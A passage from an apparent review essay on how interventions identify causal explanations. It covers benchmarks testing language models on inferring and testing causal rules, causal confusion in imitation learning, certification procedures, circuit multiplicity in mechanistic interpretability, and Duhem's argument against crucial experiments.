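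Errors on individual variables add up across a system. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 found exactly the right parents for 74% of variables but all the parents in only 28% of systems. If its errors were independent, it would find all the parents in a five-rule system 22% of the time (0.74⁵). When it did find all the parents, its rules fitted the training tables 96% of the time and passed the whole test 77% of the time. In a harder version, the models also had to work out which variables have no parents. GPT-5.4 then fitted the tables in 8% of problems, and no other language model did better, while the search programs fitted them in at least 90%.

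These scores date from February to April 2026, and newer models have appeared since. The tested models were also unusually restricted, since they couldn't run code, check their rules against the tables or revise an answer. The search programs fit nearly every problem, so a model that could write and run such a program would probably score much higher.

### Adding experiments to the same hundred systems

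The most useful part of the test compares 100 systems at three levels of evidence. The first level is the original problem. The second adds three or four tables to each problem, which the generator selected for their new combinations of values. The third adds more tables to complete this coverage, then experiments aimed at wrong models that had already been found. All three levels use the same eight test experiments.

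Batzoglou searched the answers of nine language models and the two search programs for *discovered alternatives*, which are answers that fit all the training tables but have the wrong truth table for at least one rule.

| | Original | Three or four added | Aimed at known alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tables per problem | 8–11 | 11–14 | 11–23 |
| Average coverage | 89.5% | 98.2% | 100% |
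| Systems with full coverage | 2 | 42 | 100 |
| Systems with a discovered alternative, order shown | 76 | 34 | 0 |
| Systems with a discovered alternative, order hidden | 72 | 34 | 0 |

About three-quarters of the original problems still had an alternative model that fit the results, even though the generator had already removed most of the shortcuts it could find. Adding three or four experiments cut the number of such problems by more than half. These experiments were not chosen to rule out the alternatives, so the drop is good evidence that added interventions remove false models. It isn't evidence about experiments in general, because the generator chose these for their coverage, and no version added three or four random ones for comparison.

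The drop could be misleading if the models and programs had simply solved fewer problems at the second level, since an answer that doesn't fit can't be an alternative. Batzoglou therefore also compared only the problems that a given system had fitted at both levels:

| | Problems fitted at both levels | Alternatives, original | Alternatives, three or four added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents-first program, order shown | 100 | 38 | 18 |
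| Parents-first program, order hidden | 99 | 44 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, order shown | 44 | 18 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, order hidden | 33 | 14 | 11 |

The drop remains in every row. For GPT-5.4 with the order hidden, it is only three problems, which could easily be chance, but it is clear for the search program in both versions.

### The zero at the last level

The zero in the last column is much weaker evidence, because Batzoglou added experiments until no known alternative was left. The procedure first added an experiment to refute each alternative from the second level that still fitted. It then ran the parents-first program with 50 different random seeds on each problem and refuted any alternatives this produced.

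When the language models answered the enlarged problems afresh, 328 of their answers fitted all the training tables, and all 328 also passed all the new experiments. At the second level, by comparison, 67 of 318 fitting answers had contained a wrong rule. Batzoglou describes the added experiments as aimed at the models' earlier answers, so they didn't guarantee that the new answers would be right. But the same models were likely to repeat their old mistakes, which the added experiments had ruled out. A different kind of solver might make new mistakes, and Batzoglou doesn't claim that any of the problems has a unique solution.

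"Full coverage" also promises less than it seems to. Batzoglou measured it by taking small groups of variables that come before a given variable in the causal order, nearly always groups of three, and checking whether every combination of their values occurs in the data. This is not the same as cell coverage, which can be much lower. Suppose a variable has four parents, and the data contain only these eight combinations of their values:

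0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111

Any three of the four columns show all eight possible combinations, so coverage by this measure is 100%. But half of the 16 cells are empty, so 256 rules still fit. Real tables are unlikely to be this extreme. For a variable with two or three parents, full coverage fills the truth table, although a rule with extra variables may still fit.

The measure also ignores variables that come later in the order. This matters only when the order is hidden, because the models can then use those variables and sometimes do. GPT-5.4, for example, used an effect of X2 as one of X2's causes.

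### Answers that the data already contradict

Adding experiments often made it harder for the language models to find any model that fitted the tables. With the order shown, Claude Opus 4.6 fitted the tables in 58% of problems at the first level, 38% at the second and 46% at the third. GPT-5.4 did so in 58%, 63% and 53%, and Grok 4 in 31%, 12% and 10%. More tables mean a longer prompt, so the language models seem to have had trouble keeping track of the extra data.

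A better explanation for much of the drop appears when we separate right answers from wrong ones. These are the totals for all nine language models, out of about 900 answers at each level:

| | Original | Three or four added | Aimed at known alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order shown:** fits | 254 | 186 | 191 |
| Fits, but a rule is wrong | 119 | 32 | 0 |
| Fits, and every rule is right | 135 | 154 | 191 |
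| **Order hidden:** fits | 161 | 132 | 137 |
| Fits, but a rule is wrong | 83 | 35 | 0 |
| Fits, and every rule is right | 78 | 97 | 137 |

With more evidence, wrong answers no longer fitted, so fewer answers fitted overall. The number of completely right answers rose at each step for Opus 4.6 with the order shown, from 27 to 30 to 46, but not every model improved steadily. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 15 to 8 and then to 21. Longer prompts may have done some harm, and because each model answered each of the 100 problems only once, the results leave a lot of room for chance. Each step both added evidence and lengthened the prompt, so the test can't separate their effects.

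The table also shows that language models often propose explanations that the interventions have logically ruled out. At the last level with the order shown, 191 of 900 answers were right. Nearly all of the other 709 contradicted tables in the prompt, and a few were unusable. More experiments cannot help a reasoner that submits a model its existing experiments already refute. These answers did not fail for lack of evidence, since the two search programs fitted 100 and 95 of the same 100 systems and found no alternatives.

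Hiding the order makes this failure more common. The language models gave 137 right answers at the last level when the order was hidden, compared with 191 when it was shown, but the search programs again fitted 100 and 95 systems. The systems and test experiments were the same in both versions, and very few rival explanations can have remained in either, so the language models probably struggled to search a larger space of possible rules.

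### Asking a model for a rival

In another part of the test, Batzoglou gave the same models a correct set of rules and the training tables, then asked for a different set that also fits the tables and an intervention on one variable that would distinguish the two sets. The models were far better at this than at finding the correct rules themselves.

| | Finds rules that fit, order hidden | Finds a rival and an experiment, order hidden |
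|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 95% |

Gemini succeeded in 94% of the cases where it had failed to find rules that fit. Some of the known rivals came from the tested models' own earlier answers, but excluding those cases makes little difference.

The task is easier because a model that spots a combination of inputs missing from the tables can change one rule's output for that combination and leave everything else alone. Most successful answers changed only one variable's rule. Batzoglou had also selected problems known to have a suitable rival and a single-variable experiment, so a high score doesn't show that a model could tell when no rival remains.

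*HypoSpace* (2025) tests whether language models can find every hypothesis that fits the evidence. In one task, models list all the causal graphs consistent with the results of some single-variable interventions. In another, they list Boolean rules for how genes interact, and in a third, they reconstruct stacks of blocks from a top view. The problems are small enough for a computer to list all the correct answers, so the score can reflect both how many of a model's hypotheses fit and how many are distinct.

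The models tended to return to the same few hypotheses instead of exploring the rest, a pattern known as *mode collapse*. *HypoSpace* found the same pattern when models were given real genetic data that more than 100 hypotheses fitted. This matters for choosing experiments, because a scientist who thinks of only two of the 100 will naturally pick an experiment that separates those two, and it may fail to rule out most of the others.

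### Observations that override experiments

In ReplaySCM, a model can fail because the search is hard or because it gives too much weight to the wrong evidence. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied the second problem using small neural networks of the same general type as language models, trained from scratch on invented causal systems.

In all 50 test systems, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause pushes them in opposite directions, so X and Y are negatively correlated. Similarly, if doctors give a medicine mainly to their sickest patients, people who take it can do worse than people who don't, even if it helps. Each prompt contains a few records from the system and a question about what Y would be if somebody set X to a certain value. Xun asked this question for five values of X and checked whether the predicted Y went up with X, as it should, or down. Each row of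 the table is for a network trained on prompts of that kind.

| Records in the prompt | Up (correct) | Roughly flat | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The result in the first row is expected, given the hidden common cause. The networks in the second row had experimental evidence but still often followed the correlation. The four wrong directions in the last row are about what chance would produce, because the records are noisy and even a perfectly fitted straight line would give the wrong direction about 9% of the time.

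Xun then changed the prompts without retraining the network that had learned from both kinds of record. Doubling the experimental records from two to four left the counts at 18, 13 and 19. But when Xun removed the observations, the network got the direction right in seven of the nine systems for which it gave a usable answer. In a larger check on 37 systems, Xun kept four experimental records in the prompt and varied the number of observations. With one observation, the network was right 31 times and reversed the effect once. With four observations, it was right 17 times and reversed the effect 11 times.

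The extra text did not cause the drop in accuracy. The network was right on 16 of 33 systems when given four real observations, and on 25 when Xun kept the observations' format but replaced every value with zero. With observations from a different system, it was right on 21.

Logically, once an experiment has refuted the claim that raising X lowers Y, no further observation can restore it, yet a few observations led these networks to accept it again. It may have been reasonable to give the correlation some weight, since the experimental records were noisy and, as Xun points out, the correlation has the right sign for most pairs of variables in the training systems. But a sensible reasoner would have given the experiments more weight when their number doubled.

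The 41 correct answers also call for caution, because raising X raised Y in every test system. A network that ignored the prompt and always predicted an increase would have scored 50. Xun found signs of this bias on causal systems taken from another test, where the networks almost always predicted an increase, even when the true effect was a decrease.

Xun therefore retrained the networks on systems in which the direction of the effect varied at random. On systems like those in training, the predicted effect with experiments only was on average 74% of the true one, in the right direction. With both kinds of record it was −6%, close to zero. This comparison is better evidence than the original one because a network can no longer succeed by always predicting an increase. On the systems from the other test, however, the networks still tended to predict an increase.

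Xun's main networks differ greatly from GPT-5.4, with only about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. A version with 930 million parameters reversed the effect in 14 of 44 systems with both kinds of record and in 3 of 50 with experiments only. But it responded so weakly to any evidence that it was right in only 14 of the 50 experiments-only systems. The experiments show that a network can learn to let observations override interventions, but not how often large commercial models do so.

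### Choosing which experiments to run

The models in these tests could not choose what data they received. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and let them choose their own experiments.

In the main task, the output of a greenhouse, a data centre or some other system has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find a remedy. A few of the roughly 25 controls act on the cause, and the rest relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. Their names are realistic, but their roles are assigned at random, so general knowledge is little help. Each experiment either records 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on 400 new units. At the end, the model recommends a remedy and explains the cause. The remedy has to achieve at least 90% of the best remedy's improvement.

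On average over three runs, Astra got both the remedy and the explanation right in 43% of 54 problems, Sol in 32% and Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. Scores vary considerably by chance from run to run, and Sol's were 43%, 22% and 31%.

Because the researchers know the true system, they could check how far each attempt got. These figures are from each model's first run:

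| Share of attempts in which the model ... | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
| also moved it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
| tried a remedy that works | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| recommended a remedy that works | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

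Across all the models, those that tried a working remedy recommended it 95% of the time. Models usually failed because they never ran the right experiment, which is a failure of condition 3. The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered, but then often missed the right dose or a second control. Opus 5.5 more often failed to try the helpful direction. In some problems the correlation points the wrong way, as with Xun, but here the model could have found the right direction by trying both.

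Problems with two independent causes were the hardest. No model repaired more than 6% of them, and the models' final recommendations rarely included both fixes. Fixing one cause recovers only part of the loss, so a model that stops at the first improvement will recommend only one of the two fixes needed. Finding both doesn't require testing all 300 possible pairs of the 25 controls, because once one control has helped, the experimenter can leave it at its new setting and test the others.

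Simple programs did about as well as the best model at finding remedies. One measures the system once, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, and tests the top three in both directions. It found a working remedy in 51% of problems, compared with 53% for Astra and 13% for a program that picks controls at random. The correlation program never solved a problem with two causes, and it was poor at explaining the cause.

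Chen and colleagues also looked for cases where models had enough evidence but still answered wrongly. In a second task, models received a question that specified what to compare, such as "which treatment helps without harming this group?" With no limit on the number of turns, models that had obtained strong evidence for the right answer gave that answer 91% of the time. Still, about a third of the wrong answers came from attempts that had already produced such evidence. These figures are approximate because another language model classified which evidence was strong, and it agreed with a human judge on 85% of a sample.

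Forgetting may explain some of these failures. In the repair task, a model normally sees only its latest result and its own notes, although it can also run code on the earlier data. When the researchers showed models the whole history instead, Astra's score rose from 41% to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, rose from 4% to 19%, but Sol's didn't change. Opus 5.5's score also rose by 13 points when it had 30 experiments instead of 15.

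Another approach is to train a language model to choose better interventions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) does this with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The causal graph is known, and the aim is to learn the mechanisms. At each step, the language model proposes four interventions, and a program calculates how much each would improve the current estimate of the mechanisms, then carries out the best one. Training makes the language model more likely to propose interventions like the best of the four and less likely to propose ones like the worst.

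ACE learns by comparing candidate experiments rather than from the size of the improvement each one brings. This helps because the improvements shrink about 500-fold over training, while the ranking of the candidates stays much the same. On a system of five variables, ACE had a median error of 0.61. A method that picks the experiment with the largest expected information gain had a median of 1.99, and a standard method that learns from the size of the reward had an average error of 2.08. With 30 variables, ACE's error was 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for choosing which variable to intervene on at random or in rotation.

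The trained model aimed 99.8% of its interventions at parents of variables that have two or more parents. This makes sense because such variables have more combinations of inputs to learn about, and setting the variable itself would switch off the mechanism being studied. However, the comparison may make ACE look better than it is. ACE ranks its four proposals by collecting data from the real system for each, but counts only one as the experiment. In a laboratory, that would mean running four experiments to choose one. Unless the other methods were allowed the same number of trial runs, they had less data. Also, if ACE's starting graph lacks an arrow, condition 1 fails no matter how well ACE chooses experiments.

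## Interventions on trained neural networks

A trained neural network should be easy to experiment on, because anyone with a copy can read every number in it, set any internal unit to any value, and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Giving a short account of what the network computes is much harder, and several accounts may fit its behaviour on all the data its developers have.

### Networks that pass the same test

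Developers usually test a network on *held-out data*, which are examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data. For image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, they trained groups of networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting values. In every area, networks with the same held-out accuracy behaved differently on "stress tests", such as tests on altered images or on particular groups of people.

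In an underspecified problem, two rules fit the training data equally well, and the random seed may determine which one the network learns. In a better-known problem, the wrong rule fits the data better than the right one. For example, in one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, so a network that used the marks would predict better on such photographs than one that ignored them.

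A related problem arises when a network learns to act by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings very well. But once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a car that starts with the light off will never stop for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives better. De Haan and colleagues call this error *causal misidentification*, though *causal confusion* is now the usual name.

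In a realistic driving simulator, a network that could see the car's recent path predicted an expert driver's held-out actions better than one that couldn't, but it drove only about half as far.

De Haan and colleagues treat each set of possible causes as a candidate. If the network observes n features, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ candidates. They train one network to act on any subset of the features, then let it control the system with different subsets and see which earn the most reward. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, so they assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to a subset's score, which lets them estimate the best subset from a few trials. The method found the true causes on two simple control tasks after tens of trials, and it also helped on three video games. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations worked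 on the control tasks but not on the games.

Later methods often replaced some of these experiments with prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with networks that learn to repeat the expert's previous action. Because the researchers know in advance which feature is misleading, their method needs no experiments. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues intervene on the system's initial state to decide which features to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert.

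*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases of this problem in robotics, including robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, each case has needed its own fix or an expensive series of questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

### A procedure that knows when to stop

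De Haan and colleagues look for the candidate that works best. A different aim is to show that the remaining candidates agree with the true system, even about interventions that nobody has run. Khanzadeh and colleagues give a procedure for this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*:

1. Start with all the candidates that fit the observations.
2. Among the interventions within a chosen cost limit, find the cheapest one on which at least two surviving candidates disagree.
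3. Carry it out on the real system, and discard every candidate that predicted a different outcome.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no intervention within the limit separates any two survivors.

If the true system was among the initial candidates, the procedure guarantees that every remaining candidate predicts the right outcome for every allowed intervention within the limit. If the outcomes are measured correctly, step 3 never discards the true system, so it is still a candidate at the end. All the remaining candidates make the same predictions for these interventions, so their predictions match the true system's.

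Suppose both cooling pumps are running, and the engineer sets a limit on how many can be switched off. If the limit is one, the procedure stops immediately, because the two rules for the warning lamp give the same result whichever single pump is switched off. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't cover the failure of both pumps. If the limit is two, the engineer has to switch off both pumps, which eliminates one of the rules.

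The guarantee holds for any method that keeps picking separating interventions until none is left. The method need not choose the intervention that uses the fewest resources, though it may use more in total if it doesn't. The engineer can decide when to stop without knowing the truth, because the test in step 4 uses only the surviving candidates' predictions. The procedure therefore gives a way to check condition 3, that somebody has run enough separating interventions, but only for interventions within the limit. It assumes condition 1, that the truth is among the candidates.

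### Networks that use colour or shape

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the procedure on their image classifiers. Each picture shows three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. The pointer selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The network has to classify the selected digit as "large" (5 or more) or small. In the original pictures, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish.

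The networks described earlier gave answers that didn't match the digits' shapes on 26% of single-digit edits. They had almost certainly learned to use colour, since a rule based only on colour would fail on 26.6% of the same edits. Adding pictures with random colours helped much less when they were rare. When one digit in a hundred was coloured at random, instead of one in ten, the networks still failed on 13% of edits after 60,000 pictures.

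For the certification test, they built other networks in which the information about each digit passes through a single internal unit. The candidates are then easy to list. In a simpler version with pure red and pure green ink, each unit could follow one of four rules:

| The unit is on if the digit is ... | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | off | off | on | on |
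| red | off | on | off | on |
| large and red | off | off | off | on |
| large or red | off | on | on | on |

The cells in the two middle columns never occur in the original pictures. Each of the three digits has four possible rules, which gives 64 candidates. The researchers could recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size, counting each as one change. With a limit of two changes per intervention, the procedure never needed more than six interventions. No method could guarantee fewer, because telling 64 candidates apart takes at least six yes-or-no answers.

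In the main version, the ink can have any shade between green and red, and the networks' units and outputs can take any value in a range. This makes the number of candidates infinite, so a program calculates whether any two remaining candidates could still differ by more than 0.05 in their predicted probability. Recolouring a digit from pure green to pure red has a cost of 1, and smaller colour changes have proportionally lower costs. Replacing a digit also has a cost of 1.

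With a limit of 0.5, certification took an average of 13.6 of the about 212 allowed interventions per image. Their total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for a method that tried allowed interventions at random until it could stop. The researchers checked each certificate by running every allowed intervention. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the truth was among the candidates.

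Each of these certificates applies to only one picture, so the work must be repeated for the next. A limit of 0.5 also permits small colour changes but not the replacement of a digit, and raising it to 1 increased the average number of interventions to 37.6. Running all 212 edits is easy on networks this small, and needing fewer would matter more where each experiment is hard to run.

### Certificates that are wrong

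The researchers also built three *bypass* networks, which none of the candidates describes correctly. In every candidate, the pointer's unit determines which digit the network selects. A bypass network also has a unit that responds to the pointer, but its selection depends on a separate route that none of the candidates includes.

When the researchers only edited pictures, the candidates could still describe how the network's answers depended on the pointer's colour, and every certificate was correct as a claim about behaviour. The researchers then also allowed interventions that set the pointer's unit directly. Every candidate predicts that reversing this unit makes the network select the other digit, but in a bypass network reversing it has no effect. Even so, 97% of the runs with a limit of 1 ended in a void certificate, meaning that the surviving candidates agreed with each other but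 were wrong about some allowed intervention. With a limit of 0.5, which is too low to reverse the unit completely, 37% of the runs ended this way.

The procedure fails here because it runs only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and they all give the pointer's unit the same role. In one run of the red-and-green version, the pointer selected the right-hand digit, and the procedure reversed the pointer's unit to get data on the left one. The network kept answering about the right digit, but the procedure recorded the answers as facts about the left digit. It then certified a false rule for that digit as well.

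The red-and-green bypass networks use the pointer's colour and ignore the pointer's unit. But that unit gave the correct size for 99% of digits whose colour didn't match, so an observer who looked only at what it responds to could easily conclude that the networks use the pointer's size.

The remedy is to use some interventions for which all the surviving candidates predict the same result. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of the void certificates at the larger limit. Although random interventions are inefficient when the true explanation is among the candidates, they are valuable when it is missing. In that case, the method that chose interventions at random rejected all the candidates in 97% of its runs. But rare errors take many checks to find. If the surviving candidates are wrong about 5% of the allowed interventions, it takes about 60 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding an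 error.

### Circuits inside a network

Most networks don't have one unit for each digit, so researchers have to work out which parts matter and what they do. In *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, they often look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the two standard tests of a circuit. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and disable only the circuit to see whether it is necessary.

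Researchers can also start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the corresponding activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. In it, they found 85 circuits that could each do this perfectly alone. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logical operation to every unit. The circuits had about 536 interpretations each on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

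Several interpretations can fit everything a unit does. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes "or" if we count any activity above 0.2 as "on", but it computes "and" if we count only activity above 0.6.

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple interpretations when they started from algorithms. They tried two algorithms for the task and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to parts of the network, including at least one for each algorithm. All 159 passed every interchange test. They repeated the search on networks with two to five units per hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four tasks.

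Not all these explanations are rivals in the sense used so far. If two circuits can each do a task with the rest of the network disabled, both facts are true. The circuits become rival explanations when somebody claims that one of them is *the* mechanism, because that claim has implications for what will happen when a researcher disables it. Similarly, "or" and "and" both correctly summarize the unit's activity, and they become rivals when somebody uses them to predict the effect of setting it to 0.4.

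Méloux and colleagues consider a similar reply, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it is useful for prediction or control. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an account of the components that a circuit leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because several may be equally simple, and a single extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different account.

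### Matching any network to any algorithm

In larger networks, one variable of an algorithm may be spread over many units, so researchers need a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Most use linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm perfectly if any reversible translation is allowed.

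A network's internal activity usually preserves enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and convert the result into activity that produces the required output.

In the *indirect object identification* task, a language model must complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Language models with random, untrained weights can't do this, but with a flexible translation of their internal states into an algorithm's variables, they passed 100% of the interchange tests for an algorithm that can.

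This resembles the circular definition of an intervention, under which an action counts as the intended one only if it has the predicted outcome. If researchers can adjust the translation until the outcomes match, the match is no evidence for the algorithm. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't. They also found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A match may therefore still be informative if the translation is simple, though they know of no principled way to decide how simple it has to be.

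### Different circuits in real language models

Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks may not be typical. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, therefore looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, an early language model. Their search penalises any connection used by a circuit already found. For the Anna and Tom task, it found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each got every answer right with the rest of the network disabled, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Twenty circuits found this way had only 11 connections in common.

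Each circuit also seemed necessary, since the network scored about 46% without it, slightly worse than guessing. This is odd, because removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second intact. The few shared connections may matter a great deal, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is disabled too.

There is some evidence for the first explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues narrowed the shared connections down to three, and with everything else disabled, the model still gets 86.7% of the answers right. They stress that none is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two cuts it to about 31%. A researcher who disabled connections one at a time would conclude that none of these three matters, just as experiments on single variables failed to reveal the arrow from sleep to work. The three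 also seem less dispensable as a group. When the search excluded all three, it found good circuits for each of the task's two word orders separately, but none that handled both.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that a causal test can identify a real pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. It adds that researchers who confirm a mechanism may still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, partly because other components can take over when one is disabled.

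### One mechanism or many

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models, some using words that were common in the training data and others using rare words. The circuits differed, and those for rare words were larger.

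The connections found for one group of words generally helped with the others too. If rare words had their own mechanism, a circuit found with rare words should work best on rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, internal activity was also interchangeable between common and rare words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules. The tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points.

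Bayat Makou and colleagues also show that a circuit's apparent accuracy depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. This can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The researchers in such a study perform a different intervention from the one they describe, so condition 4 fails.

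Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a less reassuring conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account. Mahale tested GPT-2 on the Anna and Tom task with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, such as how to disable a component and how to score a circuit. Fewer than half, 7,561, produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

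The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common one, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next, at 28%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. When everyone used the same scoring method, 59% of pairs still disagreed. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about the layers alone, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the search did better than chance, but not well enough for a reliable report.

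Mahale also tested whether these circuits were different versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found, and reports that the circuits' functional agreement was barely better than chance. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and functional disagreement was greatest among the smallest circuits, so some of them may be poor explanations. A careful search repeated with different words may well keep finding the same mechanism, but a published circuit is weak evidence about what another reasonable method would find. Mahale's result also comes from one small model and one task.

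### Two inputs that are always equal

A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that an algorithm can match a network perfectly and still misdescribe it. Suppose a network has two inputs that are always equal, and its output depends only on the first. Someone proposes that the output depends on the second. This account gives the right output for every input the network receives. It also passes every test that sets an internal unit, because swapping one input for the other makes no difference when they are equal. By the formal definition it is a valid abstraction of the network, but it names the wrong cause and will predict the wrong output if the inputs ever differ.

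Commenters replied that this is true of any causal explanation. For any account that is right on a given set of inputs, we can imagine a system that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on one more, so the account can't be valid without some assumption about the inputs. One commenter suggested that an explanation should state its conditions, in this case that the two inputs are equal. This allows for explanations of typical behaviour, which may be useful even if someone can construct an unusual input that breaks them. The post's author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the account a good explanation of the mechanism.

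The author seems right about this example. The two accounts imply different results when only the second input changes, and anyone can test that on a trained network. The false account passes the formal test only because the test leaves out this intervention. The inputs are like the colour and size of the digits, which always matched in the original pictures until the researchers recoloured some.

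The commenters' suggestion is still needed for the remaining cases. Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so even a careful explanation will have been tested on only some of them. Stating the range of inputs, like stating the cost limit on a certificate, lets readers know which predictions the tests support.

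## What it shows that no rival explanation was found

Researchers often report that only one explanation fits their results. This can mean three different things:

- No rival exists. Someone has proved that every other model in a stated class contradicts the evidence.
- Nobody found a rival. Someone looked for another model that fits, with limited time and methods, and failed.
- The remaining rivals agree about everything that matters. Other models fit too, but they give the same answer to the question at hand.

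Suppose the engineer with the two cooling pumps has seen the warning lamp under all four on/off combinations of the pumps. If the lamp depends only on the pumps, no rival rule exists, and the engineer can predict the lamp in every case. This doesn't exclude rules outside the stated class, such as one in which the lamp also depends on a temperature sensor.

Now suppose the engineer has seen only three combinations, and two colleagues can't think of another rule. The engineer may feel more confident, but the other rule still exists. If the engineer only wants to know what happens when one pump stops, there is no need to find it, because both rules give the same answer.

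A failed search for rival explanations does not prove that none exist. For example, Batzoglou acknowledges that the zero at the last level of ReplaySCM means only that the solvers had stopped finding alternatives.

### Duhem's case against crucial experiments

A *crucial experiment* is supposed to establish one theory by refuting its rival. In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (Duhem, 1954), the English translation of an argument from the 1900s, the French physicist Pierre Duhem denies that physics has any such experiments. His main example is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the opposite. The physicist François Arago proposed comparing the two speeds, Léon Foucault found a way to do it, and light turned out to be slower in water.

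Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, sets out the logic that Duhem attacks. Applied to light, it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Light consists of projectiles or it is a wave.
2. If light consists of projectiles, it travels faster in water than in air.
3. Light travels more slowly in water than in air.
4. Therefore light does not consist of projectiles (from 2 and 3).
5. Therefore light is a wave (from 1 and 4).

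Duhem's objection to premise 2 is that the prediction doesn't follow from the projectile hypothesis alone. Newton also assumed that matter attracts and repels the projectiles at very short distances. Foucault's result shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

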